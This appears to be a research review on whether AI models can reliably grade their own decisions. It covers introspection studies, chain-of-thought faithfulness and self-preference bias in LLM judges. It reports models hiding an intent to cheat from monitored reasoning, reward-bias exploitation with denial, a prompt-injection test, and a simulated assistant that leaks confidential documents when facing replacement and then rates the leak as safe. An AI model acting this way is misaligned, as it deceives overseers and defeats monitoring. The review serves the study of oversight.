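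*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that even when models revise their own text, the correction is superficial. Its evidence includes toxic phrases that the models failed to detect, revisions that only appended text, and internal activity that changed little. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the models it tested were not morally sensitive. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the correction is superficial but treats it as effective and tries to explain why it works.

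The ODCV-Bench results are evidence against the view that models can't recognise moral problems in their own output at all. But its models are newer and had a scoring guide, and they were looking for falsified records rather than subtle bias. A developer should therefore test whether a model can identify what was wrong with a decision, since it might give a more cautious second answer just because it was told to be careful.

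### Asking before the action

If a model can recognise a violation afterwards, a developer might as well ask it to check beforehand, when the answer can still prevent harm. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested this on ordinary tasks in which the user had supplied harmful material. Telling the models to check for safety first greatly reduced harmful responses from every model. The models also usually acted on their own verdicts, with refusals matching the result of the check more than 93% of the time.

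Agents doing longer tasks are less consistent. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on pairs of similar tasks, one harmful and one harmless. When researchers showed the models a task's pages and asked for a separate judgment, models that reasoned first said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. While carrying out the same tasks, agents often noted the conflict and went ahead anyway. With reasoning turned off, agents never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful in 98.8% of the harmful runs, so a separate question could at least bring it to the model's attention.

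*SEAM* also measures false alarms directly, which the recognition rate on ODCV-Bench does not. The models that reasoned first said to stop on 9% to 15% of the harmless tasks. Without reasoning, they said to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of the harmless ones, which is much closer to guessing.

Even with the better figures, an automatic stop would block 45 to 48 of the 50 unsafe actions among the 1,000 decisions, along with roughly 86 to 142 of the 950 safe ones. At these rates, it would be worthwhile only if letting an unsafe action through were about two to three times as harmful as blocking a safe one. That is easy to believe of deleting a team's shared work, but not of most of a coding agent's daily actions. False alarms would probably be rarer on everyday work, because the harmless tasks in *SEAM* closely resembled harmful ones.

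## What people and models know about their own reasons

An outside grader can compare the record of a decision with the rules just as well as the model that made the decision. The model has an advantage only if it knows something the record leaves out, such as why it made the decision. In the branch deletion, the record shows the user's request and the agent's command, but not whether the agent took "clean up" as permission to delete shared work or never considered that colleagues might be using the branches.

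Introspection is knowing one's own states or reasons without inferring them from one's behaviour as an outsider would. Someone who concludes that she is tired because she has made a lot of typing mistakes is not introspecting, since a colleague who saw the mistakes could conclude the same. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Under the paper's definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

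One test of introspection is whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than an equally capable model with the same data. If it can't, its account of its reasons may still be correct, but asking it is no better than asking the other model.

### People explaining their choices

Psychologists have used a similar test on people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

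Nisbett and Bellows compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, then rated her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and measured how much each detail changed the ratings. The women who read the file said how much they thought each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their ratings.

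| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer with a general description of the situation.

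The study is weaker than these correlations suggest, because each correlation rests on only five details and comparing group averages can hide what individuals know about themselves. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking study fails at least one of their criteria for showing a lack of awareness. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected their choices without being their reason for them, and a shopper who mentioned the knit might have been describing her comparison correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal.

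K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and how they are asked. They argued that people who think aloud during a task can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is still in short-term memory, while people who explain a choice afterwards may have to infer its cause. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves limited their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after the event. A model that grades its own past decision is usually explaining it afterwards, which is the less reliable kind of report.

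### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was heavily cited but no research programme was continuing its work. They had already developed a new method in a 2005 experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

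Some people justified a swapped choice with features that only the rejected face had. The invented reasons were also hard to tell from the others. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotionality.

Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an expert guide people through describing some of their choices. People detected 80% of the swaps when they had this help, compared with about 20% in the original protocol. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right mental effort. However, people can notice a swap by remembering which face they chose, even if they don't know why they chose it, so the guided descriptions may have improved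 their memory of the face without revealing their reasons.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped 8 of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps, they identified 84% of the swapped trials, including 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, even on trials where they said nothing.

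This experiment shows that people's failure to report a swap is poor evidence that they didn't notice it. It doesn't prove that people noticed the swaps in the original study, because it gave them more time to look and involved no card trick. Nor does it make people's explanations more trustworthy. Of the 10 people who never reported a swap, 8 said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. Most of the 10 had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

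### Looking inward for bias

Introspection can also make people too confident that they are unbiased. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. In one of their studies, people rated themselves against their peers, then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

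In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced part of people's claim to be less biased than their peers to introspection. People judged others' bias by their behaviour but judged their own by their thoughts, where they found no intention to be unfair. This is a poor test, because a biased person would usually find no such intention either. Once people had read about the limits of introspection, they stopped making this claim.

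People can also spot flaws in their own arguments more easily when they think someone else wrote them. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and defend their answers. They then showed each person arguments attributed to other participants, one of which was the person's own. Among those who didn't recognise it, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so thinking it was someone else's had made them more discerning, not just more hostile. Knowing how they had reached their answer had evidently not helped them see what was wrong with it.

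### Can a model predict itself?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They asked a model to predict features of its answer to a prompt they described, such as the answer's second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave the model the actual prompt and compared its answer with the prediction.

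Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new sets of questions. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was right only 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained on GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama was right 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't come from one model being better at prediction.

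Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to safety, whether Llama would change its answer when someone asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which it can do for a word or two but not for a whole review. An agent's decision after dozens of steps would presumably be even harder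 to simulate.

A model may also predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. A woman can probably predict her twin's taste in films better than a stranger's, without any access to her twin's mind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for similarity by including nearly identical models, some differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

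They gave 21 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured directly from the probabilities it assigns them:

preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model had no further advantage with its own. These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. But Binder and colleagues' comparison of Llama with GPT-4o doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation.

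Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one. Their answers were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models that read the same sentence.

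Models may nevertheless contain information about themselves that such tests miss. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. Reading another model's activity usually worked about as well, but this could be because the models tended to get the same questions right. Where one model was right and the other wrong, reading the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths questions. The factual result shows that the information exists, but not that the model can report it, because the classifiers read the activity directly.

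A 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), gives better evidence that models can report their reasons. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, such as caring twice as much about a flat's light as its size. The model could then report the weights without seeing its choices. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that similar accuracy in stockbrokers could have come from reciting the rules they were taught. Common beliefs can't explain GPT-4o's accuracy, because the weights were random. However, an outsider with the same examples could have calculated the weights.

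### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey's experiments change a model's internal activity and test whether the model notices. To count as introspection, a model's report of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The state must influence the report internally, so a report doesn't count if the model guessed it from reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state before describing it, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this condition.

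Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word such as "bread" in a model, then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

A yes is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a no is weak evidence against one, since by the earlier formula it multiplies the odds of no injection by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. The question also gave the model a strong cue. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

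Another experiment resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's internal activity before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented an explanation. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activity, which the injection had changed.

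Such a check is possible even though a model keeps no memories between requests. When a model rereads a transcript, it recomputes the activity that preceded each word, and the result is essentially the same if the earlier text is unchanged. Moving the decision to a fresh context or deleting the original reasoning changes that earlier text. A fresh context may help a grader be more critical, but it also removes most of what the grader could introspect on.

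Later studies have found that models often detect more than they report:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied an injection, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.
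- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment did better, raising detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.
- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, identified one group of components that influences whether a model reports a change at all and another that helps it report where the change occurred.

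A model may therefore deny having thoughts out of trained habit, much as Grassi's participants kept quiet about swaps. But a model that is more willing to report thoughts is not necessarily more accurate. Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

All these experiments insert something foreign into a model and test whether the model notices it. The real reason for a decision is part of the model's normal activity, so it may be harder to detect. An agent that could detect an injected thought about bread might still be unable to say why it deleted the branches.

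### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to explaining a choice afterwards. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text must contain some of the reasoning that produces the answer. But it can still leave out other influences on the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". Models became more likely to answer "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

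In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Dietz, Wale and colleagues note in *Split Personality Training* (2026) that further training that rewarded correct answers did not raise this above 28%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a developer can't assume that a reason missing from a model's written reasoning played no part in its decision.

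Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that people who monitor a model's written reasoning for harmful behaviour assume that the reasoning reflects how the model decides. Training can make this less true. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still often cheated. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

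A model that rereads its own reasoning has the same problem. If the text leaves out the intention to cheat, the model has the same incomplete account as any other reader, and it would need some other access to its reasons to know that anything was missing.

### Training models to report on themselves

A model's self-report can fail because the model doesn't know its reasons or because it won't disclose them. The second problem seems easier to fix. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains models to admit factual mistakes when asked. The researchers then gave the models hidden harmful goals to pursue alongside ordinary tasks. The fine-tuned models usually confessed when questioned, while the original models lied.

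The researchers could verify the confessions because they had written the hidden goals into the models' instructions. The models could read those goals, so confessing required honesty but little introspection.

In a harder test, Dietz and colleagues trained an "honest persona" to review a model's answers. The persona is a small set of extra weights that software switches on after the model has answered. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One bias favoured giving countries' populations in parentheses, even when irrelevant. Half of the responses in the test showed signs of these biases.

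| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona was 96.0% accurate overall, compared with 72.2% for ordinary Llama. Its written reviews often named the specific bias, although its review training never mentioned these biases. So it was using knowledge that the model had learned earlier and that ordinary Llama lacked.

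But this may be knowledge of the model's habits rather than of why it wrote a particular response. A reviewer that knows the model tends to mention populations can search any text for them. An outsider with a list of the biases could do the same, but the comparison with ordinary Llama didn't include such an outsider.

In another experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from surface clues in Gemma 3 12B. They paired responses with the wrong system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to mislead a reviewer that relied on those prompts. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma had trained on and reviewed its own responses, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on and reviewed another model's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. This estimate is rough, because the wrong prompts may also have mattered more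 for one model's responses than for the other's.

The persona usually generalised well to kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training. The main exception was made-up statistics, which it detected very poorly unless trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false, and so have nothing to confess.

### What a reason adds to a safety grade

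An accurate account of a decision can help a developer prevent the next mistake. If the agent deleted the branches because it misread the request, clearer instructions may be enough. They probably won't help if the agent saw that colleagues might need the branches and deleted them anyway to finish the task.

Introspection might also supply a fact missing from the record. Anthropic's reviewer can't always determine whether an agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. The agent could in principle have this information. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions offers some hope that it does, but the persona's trouble with made-up statistics makes this less certain.

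Knowing the reason for a decision doesn't show whether the decision was safe. An agent that deletes branches carelessly may do no harm because nobody needed them, while a careful agent may destroy a week's work because a colleague's note was out of date. A chatbot may truthfully report that it refused to discuss paracetamol because of the risk of self-harm, but the refusal still leaves a parent whose child has been poisoned without the information they need.

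Reasons can still be evidence about safety if some lead to unsafe decisions more often than others. Suppose the model says it guessed what the user wanted in 100 of its 1,000 decisions, and 20 of those were unsafe, compared with 30 of the other 900. If we learn that a decision was one of these guesses, our estimate of the chance it was unsafe rises from 5% to 20%. The model can report that it guessed, but someone has to check a sample of its decisions to find out how often its guesses are unsafe.

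A model may describe its reasons accurately and still judge them badly. Dietz and colleagues found many reviews in which the persona accurately described the bias it had exploited, argued that exploiting it was legitimate in that case, and passed the response.

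## How authorship changes the grade

A model may grade a decision differently just because the decision is its own. People do this too. For example, many people rejected their own arguments after researchers attributed them to someone else. Studies of this effect in models examine several things that are easy to confuse.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by people or other models. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others' by more than the difference in quality warrants. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to grade the same action more favourably when the conversation presents the action as its own.

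The model that deleted the branches shows self-recognition if it can pick out its command from commands that other models wrote. It shows self-preference if it rates its command as safer than an equally risky one from another model. It shows self-attribution bias if it rates its command as less risky when it appears in the model's own earlier message than when a user pastes it into a new conversation. The command is the same in both parts of that last comparison, so a difference in quality can't explain the result.

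### Recognising and preferring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When given one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognition was much weaker when the models were given one summary at a time, which is closer to how a model usually grades a decision. In that test, GPT-4 almost always answered that it had not written the summary. On average, it assigned a 4% probability to having written its own summaries and a 20% probability to having written Llama 2's.

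The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and quality can't fully explain this. When two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. So for some pairs, each model preferred its own summary, and at least one of them must have been judging by something other than quality.

To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both were more than 90% accurate. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The models did not generally prefer summaries written after training to those written before, which suggests that the training had not simply improved the summaries. The researchers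 call their results evidence of a causal link rather than proof, because some other property of the text could cause both recognition and preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation that needs no recognition. They suggest that judges favour familiar text, and that a model's own text is familiar to it because it consists of words the model considered likely. The usual measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity:

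perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(token))

where N is the number of tokens and P(token) is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. In comparisons of chatbot answers, most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. They did so to about the same extent whether or not they had written the answers themselves. The companies behind GPT-4 and other closed models don't release the probabilities this calculation needs, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small and old.

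If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also be lenient with models whose writing resembles its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges favour related models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a later study that found the same when judges followed a scoring guide. Using another model from the same company as the judge may therefore remove only part of the bias.

### How much of the preference is bias?

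GPT-4 had the largest self-preference of the eight models that Wataoka and colleagues measured. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. A judge that could recognise GPT-4's style but couldn't tell which answer was better would agree with people 88% of the time by always choosing GPT-4's, and it would score as biased on this measure.

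In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and the researchers analysed the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

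Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in 95 of those 96 pairs and in 3 of the other 4, it is correct about 97% of the times it chooses its own answer, but it misses three of its four mistakes. The same can happen when a model grades its own safety decisions, if most of them are safe.

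Even the 86% figure doesn't show that authorship matters. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not know the right answer, and might choose a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

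One version of the maths test used the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better than the right ones, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a self-preference of 20 percentage points, based on only 20 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons from several earlier studies, the same correction removed nearly 90% of the measured self-preference.

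The control reversed some results. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on news summaries, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. This casts doubt on the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues found in untrained models, but it doesn't refute their training experiment, which concerned how preference changes as recognition improves.

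Different causes of self-preference need different remedies. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judge worse at recognising the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But disguising the author can't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three models in a similar test, and only one had a positive excess.

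They also question whether writing out long reasoning first makes judges less biased. Chen and colleagues had found that judges who did this chose their own wrong answers less often. With the control in place, reasoning helped inconsistently, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more.

Blind tests of newer models also find little self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The ideas were already written, so no model could recognise its own prose, but a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time.

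Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. Choosing a story idea differs greatly from making a safety decision, but the study shows how a large raw preference can arise without bias.

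### When the action appears as the grader's own

Khullar and colleagues tested something closer to self-grading. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions in a fresh context, in a later turn and in the same turn. In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to code) for bugs in real software projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked.

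The table gives the AUROC for patches that GPT-5 wrote.

| Where the patch appeared | GPT-5 grading its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 grading GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Grader's earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn as the grade | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When grading in a fresh context, GPT-5 would rate a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 random pairs. The rate would be about 8 in 100 when the patch was in GPT-5's own earlier turn, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote the patch and the grade together.

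A fall in AUROC is worse than general leniency. Suppose a grader gives a working patch 8 out of 10 and a faulty one 3. If self-attribution raised both ratings by 2, a developer could restore the original decisions by raising the approval cutoff by 2. But if it raised only the faulty patch's rating, to 8, no cutoff could separate the two. Khullar and colleagues found something closer to the second case, with ratings rising more for faulty patches than for working ones.

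The second coding test concerned security. The researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from the project's maintainer and told the model to write something insecure, a technique called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own.

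The most extreme changes came from a simulation in which an AI assistant handling a company's email faced the threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

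Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases. They suggest this happens because the software removes the reasoning before the model grades the action, so the remaining text looks less like something the model has just produced.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

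Developers often test a grader on actions that other models or people produced. They can insert each action into the conversation as if the grader had taken it, but the grader still didn't produce the action, and that seems to matter when testing self-grading.

Accuracy fell when the model had written the patch and the patch also appeared in its own turn. Neither condition alone caused the drop, since GPT-5 graded its own patches well in a fresh context, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's patches well even when they appeared in Claude's own turn. A developer who relied on the fixed file would expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.92 or 0.89 in use.

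That comparison changes the grader as well as the author, so Claude might simply be better than GPT-5 at ignoring the format. But Khullar and colleagues tried many other pairings of author and grader, and the bias was generally largest when both were the same model, which is hard to explain by differences in skill.

Nobody has established why both conditions are needed. The model may recognise its own work, or it may be continuing a conversation in which it has already acted as though the patch were right. Someone else's patch might break that continuity because the model would have written something different. Whatever the cause, an inserted action is a poor substitute for one the model has just generated.

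The bias can still appear with inserted actions. In 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, many involving scam emails, some models rated the risk lower when the action appeared as their own. A fixed test that finds a bias is therefore informative, but a developer should take little reassurance from one that finds none.

These experiments are simpler than most real work because they mainly involved single actions, not long tasks in which an agent makes many decisions and the software summarises the earlier ones. The newest models date from August 2025. The computer-use results exclude cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or chose a safer one instead. Some of those models might have judged themselves severely.

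Only the test of code correctness had verified answers for both good and bad outputs. In the security test, every patch contained a planted weakness, so approving one was clearly a mistake, but without safe patches the test couldn't measure false alarms. For the email leaks and other risk ratings, the grade depended on the format. The experiments can't establish exactly what the right grade was, although 0 is hard to defend for leaking a confidential document.

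### Telling the grader who wrote it

In Khullar and colleagues' test, telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings. With the insecure patches in a fresh context, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author.

Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. After their blind test, they paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, then described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label was false half the time. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The selection's true author had no detectable effect on the ratings.

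The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 equals about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, only slightly more than the variation that Khullar and colleagues considered small. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, labeling proposals as the judge's own work raised their overall ratings by just 0.2 on a ten-point scale and lowered their feasibility ratings.

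A small shift in a grade matters most when the decision is close. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the authors' names on two summaries could reverse GPT-4's choice between them, at least on one set of articles. If software blocks actions above a risk cutoff, a half-point change would rarely let through an action rated 9 out of 10 for risk, but it could decide the outcome for an action near the cutoff.

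Labels also affect models differently. Compared with its blind ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections 0.28 points higher when they were labelled as its own and hardly changed its ratings when they were labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did the reverse, rating selections 0.34 points lower when they were labelled as another model's. Telling GPT-5.5 that another model chose an action might therefore make it a stricter reviewer, but could also lead it to raise more false alarms. It is probably safest to say nothing about authorship unless the developer has tested the label on cases with known answers.

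### What a fresh context fixes

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the grade there. This removes self-attribution bias by definition, because the bias is the difference between the grade an action gets in the model's own turn and the grade it gets in a fresh context. The remedy helps only if the fresh-context grades are good. In the test of code correctness, GPT-5's fresh-context grades were almost always higher for its working patches than for its faulty ones.

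Developers have reasons to keep the grading in the original conversation. A follow-up question is easy to add, and it costs less because the software can reuse its computation on the earlier text. A new conversation may also lack facts the grader needs. To judge the branch deletion, the grader must know what the user asked for and which branches were on the shared server.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript into the new context along with the action. This preserves the facts, but it can also include the agent's reassuring comments about what it did. One compromise is to hide the agent's prose from the grader, as Anthropic does with its reviewer.

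A fresh context doesn't make the grader independent, because a model that misread "clean up old branches" will probably misread it again. Results from Roytburg and colleagues suggest that such mistakes account for far more bad verdicts than favouritism, at least when a judge compares answers. Changing the format is still worthwhile because it is easy and can prevent some very large errors, but it can't replace a grader that has information the first model lacked.

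### Models that are harder on themselves

Correcting for leniency is hard because authorship shifts different models' grades by different amounts, and even in different directions. When Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the harmfulness of essays the models had not written, seven were harsher on average if the essay appeared as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74 points out of ten, while Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42.

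*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Four models created the test questions by adding such flaws to ordinary questions and documents. Each model then checked whether its own questions and those of the other three met the required standard. The first task used one passage per question, and the second used several.

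| Model | Own questions passed, first task | Same questions passed by peers | Difference, first task (points) | Difference, second task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 88.0% | 96.7% | −8.7 | −26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 97.8% | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 91.9% | +8.1 | +20.0 |
| Nova Pro | 100% | 84.4% | +15.6 | +43.0 |

Of the four models, only Claude passed its own questions less often than its peers passed them. Elsewhere, the paper reports an even larger gap on the first task, where Claude passed 75.7% of its own questions and its peers passed 97.3% of them.

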